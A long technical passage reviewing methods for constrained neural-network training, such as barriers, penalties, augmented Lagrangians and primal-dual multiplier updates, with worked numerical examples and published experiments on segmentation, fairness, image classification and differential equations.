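An estimate of L that is too low can cause a violation even if every measurement is exact. When a run moves parallel to the boundary, the half-slack rule allows a step that uses exactly half the slack if L is right. If the true L is more than twice the estimate, the same step can cross the boundary. Chen, Huang and colleagues set L to five times the largest curvature they had measured, which is a sensible margin but not a proven bound. They trained only eight weights of the language model, whereas training millions would mean far more directions to check. Curvature also often rises during training.

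The constraint qualification has to hold wherever some slack is small, including at weights the run never visits. With a single cap, it requires the gradient of the degradation to have length at least p near the boundary. This is plausible if, for example, the reference model minimizes the safety loss and degradation grows as half the squared distance from it. The gradient is zero at the start, but its length reaches 0.22 when degradation reaches 0.025, half of a cap of 0.05. The assumption then holds with p = 0.22 if "near the boundary" means a slack below 0.025, and μ has to be below 0.025 as well. With two opposed caps, like the pair on refusals in the previous section, there may be no direction that increases both slacks.

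The confidence bounds require further assumptions. Chen, Huang and colleagues work with scores in a fixed range, but a degradation measured in log-probabilities has no upper limit, so a few extreme prompts can make the sample average misleading. Limiting each prompt's contribution would solve this but would change the constraint. The samples must also be fresh at every step. If a run keeps reusing the same safety prompts, the weights adapt to them, and the measured slack can be too high by an amount that the standard error does not reflect. Drawing each batch at random from a fixed set avoids this problem, but the guarantee then covers only the average over that set.

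### "With high probability" and "always"

The exact-constraint methods of the previous section always keep every iterate feasible. A method that samples the constraint cannot guarantee this, because any finite sample might contain only mild prompts. The proofs therefore allow a failure probability of δ at each step and add these probabilities up. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that all iterates and all altered copies are feasible with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T steps.

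Making this probability high takes little extra sampling compared with the other requirements. For a total failure chance of 5% over 10,000 steps, δ has to be 0.000005. The width of the confidence bounds grows only with the square root of log(1/δ), so this takes about four times as many samples as a 5% chance at a single step. A developer who does a hundred such runs might still see a violation in up to five of them. The theorem does not limit how large that violation might be, because the proof no longer covers the rest of the run once a confidence bound has failed.

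In one of their tests, Chen, Huang and colleagues used δ = 0.05 over 2,000 steps. Tδ is then 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the run as a whole. The test still had no violations, probably because the half-slack rule and the measured error margins were more cautious than the problem required.

### Errors with a known limit

Curtis, Dezfulian and Waechter avoid probabilities by assuming a known limit on the error in the loss, its gradient, the constraint values and the constraint gradients. The barrier term has no noise because it acts on separate slack variables that the algorithm stores exactly.

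The errors can be deterministic, with the same weights giving the same wrong value every time, as they would if a developer always measured degradation on the same 100 prompts. Reusing data undermines the confidence bounds, but it is therefore harmless here as long as the limit on the errors holds at all weights the run visits. However, a sample of prompts can never establish that limit with certainty.

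The tradeoff is that iterates may violate the constraints during the run. Curtis, Dezfulian and Wächter consider it inefficient to enforce nonlinear constraints at every iterate, so they require only the slack variables to stay positive. Each step combines a move that reduces the mismatch between the slack variables and the measured constraints with a move that lowers the barrier objective. The algorithm accepts the step if a weighted sum of the mismatch and the barrier objective falls enough, and it relaxes this test to allow for measurement error in the same way as Dezfulian and Wächter's line search.

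The convergence result covers a single barrier problem with μ fixed. It guarantees that in at least one iteration, a measure of how far the point is from satisfying that problem's first-order conditions falls below a threshold set by the error limits. Further steps do not lower the threshold, and the theorem does not specify which iteration meets it. There is no guarantee as μ goes to zero, because noise may prevent the run from ever solving one barrier problem well enough to justify moving on to the next. The paper offers only a rule of thumb for lowering μ.

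A point can satisfy the measured constraint and still violate the true one. If the slack variable is 0.0099 and exactly matches the measured constraint, a measurement error of up to 0.02 means the true violation may be as large as 0.0101. To rule this out, a developer would have to tighten the cap by the full error limit.

The theorem also requires the constraint gradients to be large relative to their noise. With one constraint, the vector formed by the measured gradient and the slack variable must eventually stay longer than the largest possible error in the gradient. Small safety batches could easily violate this condition, because the noise in a minibatch gradient is often larger than the gradient itself.

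## What theory predicts for penalties, augmented Lagrangians and primal-dual methods

Barriers work only inside the limit. Penalties and multipliers work on both sides of it, but they usually need violations to work. In the running example, minimizing ½(θ − 2)² subject to θ ≤ 1, the task loss pulls the weight outward at the limit with a strength equal to the multiplier, which is 1. A run can settle near the limit only if the constraint term pushes back equally hard on average. A barrier produces that push from a small slack, while the other methods produce it from a present or past violation.

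### Quadratic and absolute-value penalties

A quadratic penalty method minimizes

f(θ) + (ρ/2) max(0, c(θ))².

The penalty's push is ρ times the violation, so the run settles where the violation is about λ/ρ. In the example, the violation is exactly 1/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 100, the run ends 0.0099 outside the limit, whereas the barrier solution at μ = 0.01 lies 0.0099 inside it. The penalty solution's task loss is about 0.01 below the constrained optimum because violating the constraint lowers the loss.

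The two problems are about equally hard to optimize. The curvature is 101 at the penalty solution and 103 at the barrier solution, so gradient descent is stable for step sizes below about 0.02 in both cases. In general, a solution at distance d from the limit, on either side, has a curvature of about λ‖∇c‖²/d.

Gradient noise rarely brings a penalty run back within the limit. With η = 0.001 and gradient noise of 1, the weight fluctuates around the penalty solution with a standard deviation of 0.0023. The limit is more than four standard deviations away, so practically every iterate violates the constraint once the run has settled. A developer can offset the violation by tightening the limit by λ/ρ, which is 0.01 here, but this requires a good estimate of λ.

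Errors in the measured constraint affect penalties and barriers differently. At the penalty solution, an error of 0.005 strengthens or weakens the push by 0.5. At the barrier solution for μ = 0.01, the same error strengthens the push by about 1.0 or weakens it by about 0.3, and a larger error can turn it outward. A penalty never pushes outward, and because it responds only to positive readings, noise strengthens its average push. With a safety batch of 100 prompts and an error of 0.05, the point where the average gradient vanishes moves from a violation of 0.0099 to a slack of about 0.024. Shrinking the safety batch should therefore keep a quadratic-penalty run further inside the constraint but make a barrier run more likely to cross it.

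An absolute-value penalty, ρ max(0, c(θ)), is exact, meaning that the minimum lies on the limit for any finite ρ larger than λ. With ρ = 0.5, the penalty is too weak and the run settles at θ = 1.5.

The difficulty is the kink at the limit, where the gradient changes from −1 just inside to +9 just outside when ρ = 10. At η = 0.01, a run that crosses the limit jumps back by 0.09 and then takes about nine steps of 0.01 to reach it again. The inward and outward pushes balance when the share of iterates outside is about λ/ρ, which is a tenth here. Gradient noise does not change this share, and a smaller step size shrinks the violations without making them less frequent. Cutting the share to about 1% requires ρ = 100, but each correction at η = 0.01 then moves the weight almost all the way back to 0.

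### Augmented Lagrangians

In an augmented Lagrangian method, the multiplier supplies most of the push. The method minimizes

f(θ) + (1/2ρ)[max(0, λ + ρc(θ))² − λ²]

over θ, then sets λ to max(0, λ + ρc(θ)), and repeats.

With ρ = 10 and λ starting at 0, the first minimization in the example ends with a violation of 0.0909 and raises λ to 0.909. The second ends with a violation of 0.0083 and the third with 0.00075. Each round divides the violation by 1 + ρ, while the curvature stays at 11. A pure quadratic penalty would need ρ of about 1,330 to match the third round, with a step size more than a hundred times smaller. Every round still ends outside the limit because λ approaches its correct value from below, but a run that started with λ = 2 would approach the limit from inside.

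These figures assume exact minimizations, which network training cannot provide. The algorithm in *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks* (Lavado, Soares and Micheletti, 2023) replaces each minimization with one pass through the training data. It then updates the multiplier if the violation has fallen by a required factor, and otherwise raises the penalty weight, up to a maximum. Hounie and colleagues keep the penalty weight fixed and take a few gradient steps on the language model between multiplier updates.

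### The multiplier has to be paid for in violations

A primal-dual method drops the quadratic term and alternates two updates:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ c(θ)), θ ← θ − η(∇f(θ) + λ∇c(θ)).

Here η_λ is the multiplier's step size. After λ last leaves zero, every update adds exactly η_λ c(θ). Summing the updates gives

Σ c(θ) = λ/η_λ,

where the sum runs over the iterates since then and counts slack as negative violation. The identity is pure bookkeeping, so it holds for any network, step size or batch. With minibatches, c(θ) is the measured value.

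A run that starts at λ = 0 can therefore reach the right multiplier only by violating the constraint. Suppose a fine-tuning run has a cap of 0.05 and a true multiplier of 2. With η_λ = 0.01, the violations must add up to a net 2/0.01 = 200, which over 1,000 steps is an average of 0.2, four times the cap. With η_λ = 1, the average falls to 0.002. Until the run first exceeds the cap, λ stays at zero and the method trains as if there were no constraint, so the slack at the start does not count toward the sum.

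Starting at a positive λ₀ reduces the sum to (λ − λ₀)/η_λ, but Ramirez and colleagues note that the choice of λ₀ is as arbitrary as that of a penalty weight. Unlike a fixed penalty weight, however, later updates can correct it. In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) discuss dual restarts, which reset λ to zero whenever the constraint holds with slack. They warn that a noisy measurement can trigger a reset by mistake. By the identity, the run must then accumulate enough violation to rebuild the whole multiplier.

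### When the run oscillates

In the example, a run that starts inside reaches the limit with λ = 0. What happens next depends on the ratio r = η_λ/η. For small steps, the deviations from the solution shrink or swing according to the roots of

z² + z + r = 0,

which are z = (−1 ± √(1 − 4r))/2. If r is above 1/4 the roots are complex, and the weight swings back and forth across the limit while the swings die out. The table gives the largest violation and the largest slack on the first swing back. The last column is the net violation summed over the steps at η = 0.01.

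| r | Largest violation | Slack on the swing back | Net violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | none | 10,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | none | 400 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1 |

A multiplier that changes slowly avoids oscillation but lets the run nearly reach the unconstrained optimum before pulling it back, while a fast one keeps violations small but produces many of them. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that convergence proofs have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the weights, which implies that many iterates violate the constraint before the multiplier takes full effect.

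For a task loss with curvature h, oscillation starts when r exceeds h²/(4‖∇c‖²). If h is ten times smaller, this threshold is a hundred times lower, or 0.0025 in the example. Networks usually have many directions in which the loss is nearly flat, so theory predicts oscillation at almost any practical setting, and some language-model runs do oscillate.

### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues recognized the plain update as integral control, in which the correction depends on the accumulated error. Such a controller reacts late because the multiplier keeps rising as long as there is any violation. The multiplier therefore peaks just as the run returns to the limit, and then pushes the weights too far inside the limit.

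The standard remedy is to add a term proportional to the current error, which gives proportional-integral (PI) control:

λ = max(0, κ_p c(θ) + η_λ Σ c(θ)).

In the example, this changes the equation to z² + (1 + κ_p)z + r = 0. At r = 10, a κ_p of 5.3 is just enough to remove the oscillation. The largest violation falls from 0.25 to 0.12, and the run returns to the limit without overshooting. But the net violation is still λ/η_λ, because the new term is zero once the run settles at the limit. PI control reduces the net violation only by making a larger η_λ usable.

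There is a way around even this. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, analyze a version that updates λ step by step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ c(θ) + κ_p[c(θ) − c(θ_previous)]).

This multiplier can rise while the constraint still holds, if the slack is shrinking quickly. With the same settings and a start at θ = 0, where the slack is 1, the run in the example approaches the limit but never crosses it. A run that starts too close to the limit can still cross it. With a starting slack of 0.05, the run violates the constraint by up to 0.087.

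Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adds a third term, the derivative term, which is proportional to how fast the constraint value changes. Stooke and colleagues describe this term as predictive but prone to instability. In the example, a derivative term with weight κ_d and no proportional term makes oscillation start at r = 1/(4(1 + κ_d)), a lower r than with no correction.

Momentum on the multiplier is even worse. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that positive momentum is a form of PI control with a negative κ_p and a moving average, so it raises λ fastest when the violation is already shrinking. In the example with η = η_λ = 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, swings take about six times as long to die out as under plain ascent with the same long-run speed (η_λ = 0.1). In Sohrabi and colleagues' test on a linear classifier with a separate constraint for each example, gradient ascent, momentum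 and Adam all failed to converge to the correct multipliers, and PI control succeeded only with a κ_p of at least 1.

The main drawback of PI control is that it passes noise in the measured constraint to the multiplier. If the measurement has an error of 0.05, a κ_p of 5.3 makes the multiplier jump by about 0.27 from step to step. At r = 100, removing oscillation requires a κ_p of 19, which makes the jumps about as large as the multiplier itself. Sohrabi and colleagues smooth the proportional term with a moving average, which reduces the noise but also delays the response.

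Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the step-by-step version is closely related to an augmented Lagrangian method that takes one gradient step per multiplier update, with κ_p in the role of ρ. For equality constraints and suitable starting values, the two produce identical weights, even with Adam. For inequalities, they can follow different paths but share the same stable solutions. The relation no longer holds if the method takes several weight steps per multiplier update. κ_p cannot grow without limit because a very large value makes the problem ill-conditioned, as a very large ρ does.

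### Nonconvex networks and the duality gap

So far the multiplier had a correct value at which the weights settle on the limit. In a nonconvex problem, no such value may exist. Ramirez and colleagues give an example with one weight between 0 and π/2:

minimize cos θ subject to sin θ ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.5, the solution is θ = π/6, where the loss is 0.866. If we instead minimize cos θ + λ sin θ for a fixed λ, the minimum is always at one end of the range because the function is concave. For λ below 1, the minimum is at θ = π/2, which violates the constraint by 0.5. For λ above 1, it is at θ = 0, where the constraint holds with slack but the loss is 1. At λ = 1 both ends are equally good, so no λ gives π/6.

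The dual problem is to find the λ that maximizes the minimum of f(θ) + λc(θ) over θ. In convex problems with a strictly feasible point, this maximum equals the best feasible loss. Here the maximum is 0.5, at λ = 1, which is below the best feasible loss by a duality gap of 0.366.

A mixture of two models can reach the dual value. If a developer flips a coin to answer each query with either the model at θ = 0 or the one at θ = π/2, the average of sin θ and the average loss are both 0.5. This mixture has a lower loss than any single feasible model and satisfies the constraint on average, but one of its two models violates the constraint by 0.5.

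Many guarantees for primal-dual training cover only mixtures, in which the model is chosen at random from several sets of weights. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) treats training as a game between the weights and the multipliers. It gives an example in which no single pair of weights and multipliers is an equilibrium, although a mixed equilibrium exists under general conditions. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) warns that without such a pair, training may oscillate between solutions and never converge. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) likewise provides feasibility guarantees for choosing at random among the iterates.

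Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, show how serious the problem can be in a fairness task. Once training accuracy had settled, at least one constraint was violated on 85% of the iterations they plotted. But they also explain why final models often do well in practice. Common losses are convex in a model's outputs, even though they are not convex in its weights. A network flexible enough to come within ν of any function in a suitable convex class therefore has a duality gap of at most

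Mν(1 + Σλ),

where M limits how fast the losses change with the outputs. With M = 1, ν = 0.01 and multipliers that sum to 2, the gap is at most 0.03.

Their bound on constraint values is much weaker because it shrinks only with the square root of ν. With the same numbers and favorable values for its other constants, it lets constraint values differ from those of the ideal solution by 0.49, about ten times a cap of 0.05. The bound is also for exact minimizers at the optimal multipliers, which a training run may not find.

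Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, find the same split between loss and feasibility in kernel methods, which are easier to analyze than networks. They use a result that the duality gap is zero for rich enough classes, but even then the dual problem determines only an average of constraint values over several near-optimal models. One model is enough if the dual function has no kink at its maximum. The cosine example has a kink at λ = 1, where the best θ jumps from one end of the range to the other.

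### Why the quadratic term helps

An augmented Lagrangian adds curvature of about ρ‖∇c‖² along the constraint gradient. At the solution of the cosine example, the ordinary Lagrangian has a curvature of −1.15 and the quadratic term adds 0.75ρ, so the solution becomes a local minimum for any ρ above 1.54, and gradient steps can settle there. A barrier and a quadratic penalty add the same kind of curvature, but a fixed multiple of the constraint does not. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the solution with PI control at every cap they tested, provided κ_p was large enough.

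Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien state that, under standard regularity conditions, a run that starts near any strict local solution converges to it if ρ is large enough and the steps are small enough. The required ρ depends on the solution, which nobody knows in advance.

Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) prove in *AL-CoLe* that the augmented Lagrangian closes the duality gap under mild conditions on the losses and the feasible set. They also prove that later iterates approach feasibility without averaging, so a developer can keep the last one. In their small test on predicting reoffending, changing a person's recorded gender altered 7.6% of predictions from the last iterate of the ordinary method and 1.5% with the augmented method.

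The proof assumes that each round comes closer than the last to the lowest possible value of the augmented Lagrangian over all weights. No method can guarantee this for a neural network, so the theorem explains the advantage but doesn't guarantee it for a given run. Rahimi and colleagues also object on practical grounds that the developer has to tune the penalty weight along with the multipliers, and that this tuning is prone to ill-conditioning.

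### Two methods for noisy constraints

Bosák and colleagues compare their penalty-barrier method with two others designed for minibatches. One of these, the stochastic smoothed augmented Lagrangian method, adds a term (q/2)‖θ − z‖² to the augmented Lagrangian, where z is a slowly moving average of past weights. Each step draws a minibatch, updates λ, takes a gradient step on θ, and moves z a little toward θ. The extra term adds curvature q in every direction, which offsets negative curvature in the network's loss if q is large enough. Because z follows θ, the term slows training without keeping the weights near their starting values. The existing analysis covers nonconvex losses but only linear constraints, so it does not apply to a cap on degradation.

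The switching subgradient method chooses each step without a multiplier, using subgradients, which extend gradients to functions with kinks. If the largest measured constraint value is above a tolerance, the step lowers that constraint; otherwise, it lowers the task loss. The method's theory allows noisy constraints that are convex or weakly convex (convex after adding a large enough quadratic).

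With equal step sizes and a tolerance of zero, a settled run should violate the constraint at a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of its iterates, because loss steps move outward λ times as far as constraint steps move inward. This is half the iterates in the running example and two-thirds at λ = 2. Switching to constraint steps at a slack of 0.02 instead would keep every iterate in the example feasible at η = 0.01, because each step moves the weight by only about 0.01. This requires accurate measurements, since a measurement error of 0.05 would often make the method choose the wrong kind of step.

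### Constraints or fixed penalties?

Many developers instead minimize f(θ) + w c(θ) with a fixed weight w. Ramirez and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that this is the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. Their first argument is the cosine example, which no choice of w solves.

Their second argument is that penalty weights are hard to tune. In a sparsity task, they needed seven full training runs to find a weight that brought the network close to the required size. In a small classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude brought it to that target, but 15 of the same 20 values worked as step sizes for the multiplier. The five that failed were the smallest, which made the multiplier grow too slowly, as the accumulated-violation identity predicts. Ramirez and colleagues concede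 that a finer search might well find a suitable weight.

The third argument is that a stated cap helps accountability, because raising it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning.

They also set out the case for penalties, and agree that a penalty describes the problem better if the quantity is a preference without a clear threshold. Penalties also fit existing training code and often give acceptable results. They reply that a multiplier fits the same code, adding 5.2% to the running time in one test and 1.6% in another, and that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement. They answer the objection that constrained training is noisy and may oscillate by arguing that the penalized problem is just as noisy and nonconvex, and that the difficulty then lies in choosing the weight.

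That answer is correct for the final model but not for the path to it. In the running example, a fixed weight of 1 or more takes the run from θ = 0 toward the limit without violating the constraint, whereas a plain primal-dual run from λ = 0 must violate it. The advantage depends on knowing the multiplier. A weight of 0.9 ends at a violation of 0.1, and if the loss were ten times flatter, the same error in the weight would produce a violation of 1. A developer who can train twice could use the multiplier from the first run as λ₀ in the second, which removes most of the net violation while still allowing corrections to λ.

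Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing a constraint directly where its structure allows, which removes the need for a penalty weight or multiplier. For a cap on the distance from the original weights, the developer can scale the total change in the weights back to the permitted length whenever a step exceeds it. This keeps every iterate feasible regardless of noise. A cap on average degradation can't be enforced this way because nobody knows how to compute the nearest set of weights that satisfies it.

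## Experiments on networks trained from scratch

Most published comparisons of constraint methods on neural networks start from random weights. A network with random weights usually violates the constraint, so an ordinary log-barrier method cannot start from it. Researchers have responded by changing the barrier or by leaving it out of the comparison. Some constraints raise a different problem, because an untrained network can satisfy them by performing equally poorly on everything.

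### A barrier with a finite slope

The best-known early repair is the log-barrier extension, which *Constrained Deep Networks* introduced in 2019. Deep-learning researchers had mostly avoided barriers until then, since finding weights that satisfy the constraints is itself a hard training problem. The extension replaces −μ log s with

- −μ log(−c) if c ≤ −μ²,
- c/μ − μ log(μ²) + μ otherwise.

At the join, where the slack is μ², the straight line has the value −μ − μ log(μ²) + μ. The first and last terms cancel, leaving −μ log(μ²), which is the value of the logarithmic piece. The slopes also match, since the logarithmic piece has slope μ/μ² = 1/μ there. The curvature drops from 1/μ³ to zero, so the function is only once differentiable, although *Constrained Deep Networks* describes it as twice differentiable. Gradient descent needs only the first derivative.

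The straight line allows training to start outside the limit, but it also makes the barrier finite there. The extension is then an absolute-value penalty with weight 1/μ, which must exceed the multiplier to keep the solution inside the limit. The experiments started at μ = 0.2, a slope of 5, and divided μ by 1.1 after every epoch (one pass through the data). In a convex problem with a multiplier of 10, the slope would exceed the multiplier after eight epochs, and the solution would lie inside the limit from then on.

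If the problem is convex and the solution is feasible, the classical guarantee still holds, and the task loss is within mμ of the optimum. On the linear part of the barrier inside the limit, the implied multiplier is 1/μ and the slack is below μ², so their product stays below μ. However, the proof does not guarantee that the solution is feasible.

### The segmentation experiments

The tests were in image segmentation, where a network decides for each pixel whether it belongs to an object. The networks saw few or no labeled pixels and had to learn mainly from constraints on the shape they predicted. There were three tasks:

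- **Two circles.** Each of 1,100 artificial images showed two circles of equal size, and the target was the darker one. The predicted area had to be within 10% of the true area, and its center within 20 pixels of the true center in each direction.
- **Prostate scans with boxes.** The network knew only a box around the prostate. Strips across the box had to contain some of the object, nothing outside the box could belong to it, and the object could not be larger than the box.
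- **Prostate scans with dots.** The network had a few labeled dots inside the prostate and a limit on its size.

The prostate scans came from 50 patients, and the scans from ten of them were used for validation. The table gives the Dice score on the validation images, where 1 is a perfect match with the true shape and 0 is no overlap.

| Method | Two circles | Prostate, boxes | Prostate, dots |
|---|---|---|---|
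| Standard multipliers | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.752 |
| Multipliers on violations only | 0.798 | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| Log-barrier extension | 0.945 | 0.813 | 0.823 |
| Training on all pixel labels | 0.998 | 0.880 | 0.880 |

A quadratic penalty also scored 0.000 on the box task. A network that marks every pixel as background would get that score and satisfy two of the three box constraints. *Constrained Deep Networks* attributes the difference to how the methods treat constraints that already hold. A penalty has zero gradient for these constraints, so a step that repairs one constraint can break another. The barrier's gradient stays nonzero and grows as the slack shrinks. The extension also kept more constraints satisfied from one epoch to the next than the other methods.

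This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once. The extension has a nonzero slope inside the limit, and its slope outside the limit grows by 10% per epoch. The comparison did not include an absolute-value penalty with the same growing weight, which would have separated the two effects.

*Constrained Deep Networks* criticizes the violations-only method because one of its multipliers had grown to an average of 350 million after 200 epochs, which made the constraints hard to balance. If the extension's schedule ran for 200 epochs, the slope on any violated constraint would reach about 950 million. But the extension would put almost no push on a constraint with ample slack at that stage, whereas the violations-only multipliers never fall.

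The reported spreads are over the last ten epochs of training, not over repeated runs, so they are weak evidence of how much the scores depend on chance. The extension slowed training by at most 5%, compared with nearly 25% for the two multiplier methods. These results date from a period when networks were much smaller, and they are now useful mainly for showing that a barrier-like term can balance many competing constraints when simple penalties fail.

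### Fairness limits that an untrained network nearly meets

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2026) compares four constrained training methods on US census data. In the first task, a small network predicts whether a resident of Oklahoma earns more than $50,000. Its average losses for white residents and for everyone else must differ by at most 0.005.

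With random weights, the loss is about 0.7, close to the 0.693 that a network gets by predicting 50% for everyone. Both groups have nearly the same loss at this point, so the untrained network almost satisfies the constraint even though its predictions are useless. Some methods satisfied the constraint by training very little. The table shows results on validation data, averaged over the end of five 30-second runs.

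| Method and setting | Loss | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| Fixed fairness term, weight 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| Fixed fairness term, weight 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| Fixed fairness term, weight 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.445 | 0.007 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.447 | 0.007 |
| Stochastic ghost method | 0.475 | 0.015 |
| Switching subgradient, constraint step 0.04 | 0.567 | 0.003 |
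| Switching subgradient, constraint step 0.05 | 0.626 | 0.000 |

The two augmented Lagrangian methods reduced the violation by about two-thirds and raised the loss by about 0.04. On average they still exceeded the limit, and the violation varied by about as much as its mean. The switching method, which lowers either the loss or the constraint at each step, reached zero violation only with a loss not far below that of the untrained network. The ghost method, which solves a small constrained subproblem at every step, had the noisiest runs.

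The fixed fairness term shows how hard it can be to choose a weight. With a weight of 2, the network was modestly unfair, and with a weight of 4 it learned almost nothing. The comparison with the constraint is not quite even, because the term penalizes differences in accuracy while the constraint concerns differences in loss.

A second task used five marital-status groups in Virginia and required each group's loss to be within 0.05 of the average over groups. This time the fixed term penalized the same quantity as the constraint. At its best weight, 0.4, it did slightly better than the smoothed augmented Lagrangian, with a loss of 0.512 and a largest violation of 0.001. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian had losses between 0.530 and 0.542, with almost no violation at any of its four settings. It needed little tuning, whereas lowering the fixed term's weight to 0.3 gave a violation of 0.030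 and raising it to 0.5 increased the loss to 0.550.

Limiting the difference in loss did not always make the predictions fairer in other ways. In the Oklahoma task, the plain augmented Lagrangian reduced the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions on the test set from 0.098 to 0.058. But a measure of whether predictions are equally reliable for both groups worsened from 0.061 to 0.221.

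Kliachkin and colleagues did not test a barrier method. They also found no algorithm that is guaranteed to converge when the constraints are noisy and nonconvex and have kinks, as those of ReLU networks do. The barrier guarantees described earlier allow noisy constraints but do not cover such constraints when they have kinks, because they require smooth functions and a strictly feasible starting point.

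### How the stochastic penalty-barrier method works

Several of the same researchers then developed a method that does have a barrier-like part. The stochastic penalty-barrier method of Bosák and colleagues adds a term λpφ(c/p) for each constraint, where p is a positive penalty parameter. In one of its two versions, the function φ is

- t + t²/2 for t ≥ −1/2,
- −¼ log(−2t) − 3/8 for t < −1/2.

The term is logarithmic when the slack is more than p/2 and quadratic otherwise, including outside the limit. The two pieces join more smoothly than those of the 2019 extension, since both have value −3/8, slope 1/2 and curvature 1 at t = −1/2.

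The slope of φ is exactly 1 at the limit, so the term pushes with strength λ there. With the correct λ, the run can settle exactly on the limit, whereas an ordinary barrier solution keeps a slack of μ/λ. In this respect the method is closer to an augmented Lagrangian than to an interior-point method.

After each gradient step, the algorithm updates the multiplier from the minibatch reading ĉ:

λ ← γλ + (1 − γ)λφ′(ĉ/p).

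A violation multiplies λ by more than 1 and slack multiplies it by less than 1, with γ controlling how slowly λ changes. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, a measured violation of 0.05 raises λ by 5%, and the same amount of slack lowers it by 5%. If λ starts too low, it can rise only through violations. When the measured values are small and p is fixed, doubling λ takes an accumulated net violation of about p log 2/(1 − γ), or 0.69 with these numbers.

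If p = ρλ, where ρ is a constant chosen by the user, then near the limit the multiplier update is exactly the additive one used in ordinary multiplier methods, since λφ′(c/p) = λ(1 + c/p) = λ + c/ρ. Bosák and colleagues tried this rule for p and an adaptive rule, which shrinks p while a constraint is violated and lets it grow again once the constraint holds.

Both rules keep p between fixed lower and upper bounds, whereas classical penalty-barrier methods drive it to zero. The lower bound limits the minibatch bias described earlier, which grows as p shrinks. It also keeps the multiplier from reacting too strongly to noise. A reading that is 0.05 too high multiplies φ′ at the constraint limit by 1.5 when p = 0.1 and by 6 when p = 0.01. The lower bound is a compromise, because a smaller p helps when a run has trouble becoming feasible.

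The method has a partial convergence theorem. If the weights stay bounded, the step sizes shrink suitably and γ approaches 1 fast enough, then λ and p converge, and the weights approach stationary points of the resulting objective. The theorem does not guarantee that the constraint holds, because the multiplier can converge to a wrong value. It also does not cover the experiments, which used Adam instead of plain stochastic gradient steps and kept γ constant.

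Bosák and colleagues use a small example to explain why a stronger theorem is hard to prove. A network with one ReLU unit and two weights starts with a negative input to the unit, so its output is zero and small changes in the weights have no effect. The gradients of the loss and the constraint are therefore both zero, and this method, the augmented Lagrangian method and the switching method cannot change the weights, however far the network is from the feasible region. Starting from a feasible model avoids this particular problem.

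### Eight tests, and what "better" means in them

The experiments covered five classification tasks and three differential equations, with five random seeds each. The first classification task capped the norm of each layer's weights. The other four limited the difference in average loss between any two groups to 0.1. The groups were demographic groups in census data or image classes in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small color images. In the differential-equation tasks, the loss measured how far a network's output was from satisfying the equation, and the constraints required the output to match given boundary or starting values with a mean squared error of at most 0.0001.

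Each cell gives the final training loss, with the largest violation in parentheses. The Adam runs have no constraint in the first five rows and a fixed penalty in the last three.

| Task (number of constraints) | Adam | Penalty-barrier | Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norms (6) | 0.186 (52.4) | 0.373 (0) | 0.373 (0) | 0.383 (0) |
| US census (30) | 0.305 (0.210) | 0.350 (0.002) | 0.351 (0) | 0.623 (0) |
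| Dutch census (306) | 0.394 (0.497) | 0.470 (0.006) | 0.478 (0.003) | 0.669 (0) |
| CIFAR-10 (90) | 0.161 (0.167) | 0.016 (0) | 1.380 (0) | 2.203 (0) |
| CIFAR-100 (9,900) | 0.000 (0) | 0.001 (0) | 4.577 (0) | 4.587 (0) |
| Helmholtz equation (1) | 0.153 (0.0085) | 4,010 (0.0001) | 5,347 (0) | 6,461 (0.0025) |
| Burgers equation (2) | 0.000 (0.4901) | 0.000 (0) | 0.000 (0) | 0.000 (0.4945) |
| Klein–Gordon equation (3) | 14.4 (79.9) | 0.252 (0.0002) | 0.243 (0.0014) | 10,196 (0.3459) |

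Bosák and colleagues report clear wins over the augmented Lagrangian on the two image tasks, a similar loss with a smaller constraint violation on the Klein–Gordon equation, and ties on the other five.

The penalty-barrier method's apparently large win on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence about how well it handles constraints. A network that gives each of the 100 classes equal probability has a loss of log 100, or 4.605, on every image, so all class losses are equal and every constraint holds. The augmented Lagrangian and switching methods ended with almost exactly this loss. The penalty-barrier method fitted the training images nearly perfectly, with an average loss of 0.001 over 100 equally large classes. Even if one class accounted for all of that loss, its own average would be only about 0.1, so the constraints hold almost automatically. Adam reached the same result without constraints. The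 penalty-barrier method was better in that its constraint terms did not stop the network from learning.

The CIFAR-10 results are more informative, because Adam violated the constraint while the penalty-barrier method satisfied it and reached a lower loss. Bosák and colleagues suggest that the constraints kept the optimizer from concentrating on the easier classes.

Minibatch noise may explain why the other methods stayed near chance accuracy. Each CIFAR-100 minibatch had 400 images, or four per class. If the loss varies between images with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two class averages has an error of about 0.7, seven times the limit. Errors this large would repeatedly produce apparent violations where none exist. The noise vanishes only when all images have nearly the same loss, which happens when a network is guessing or when it fits every image.

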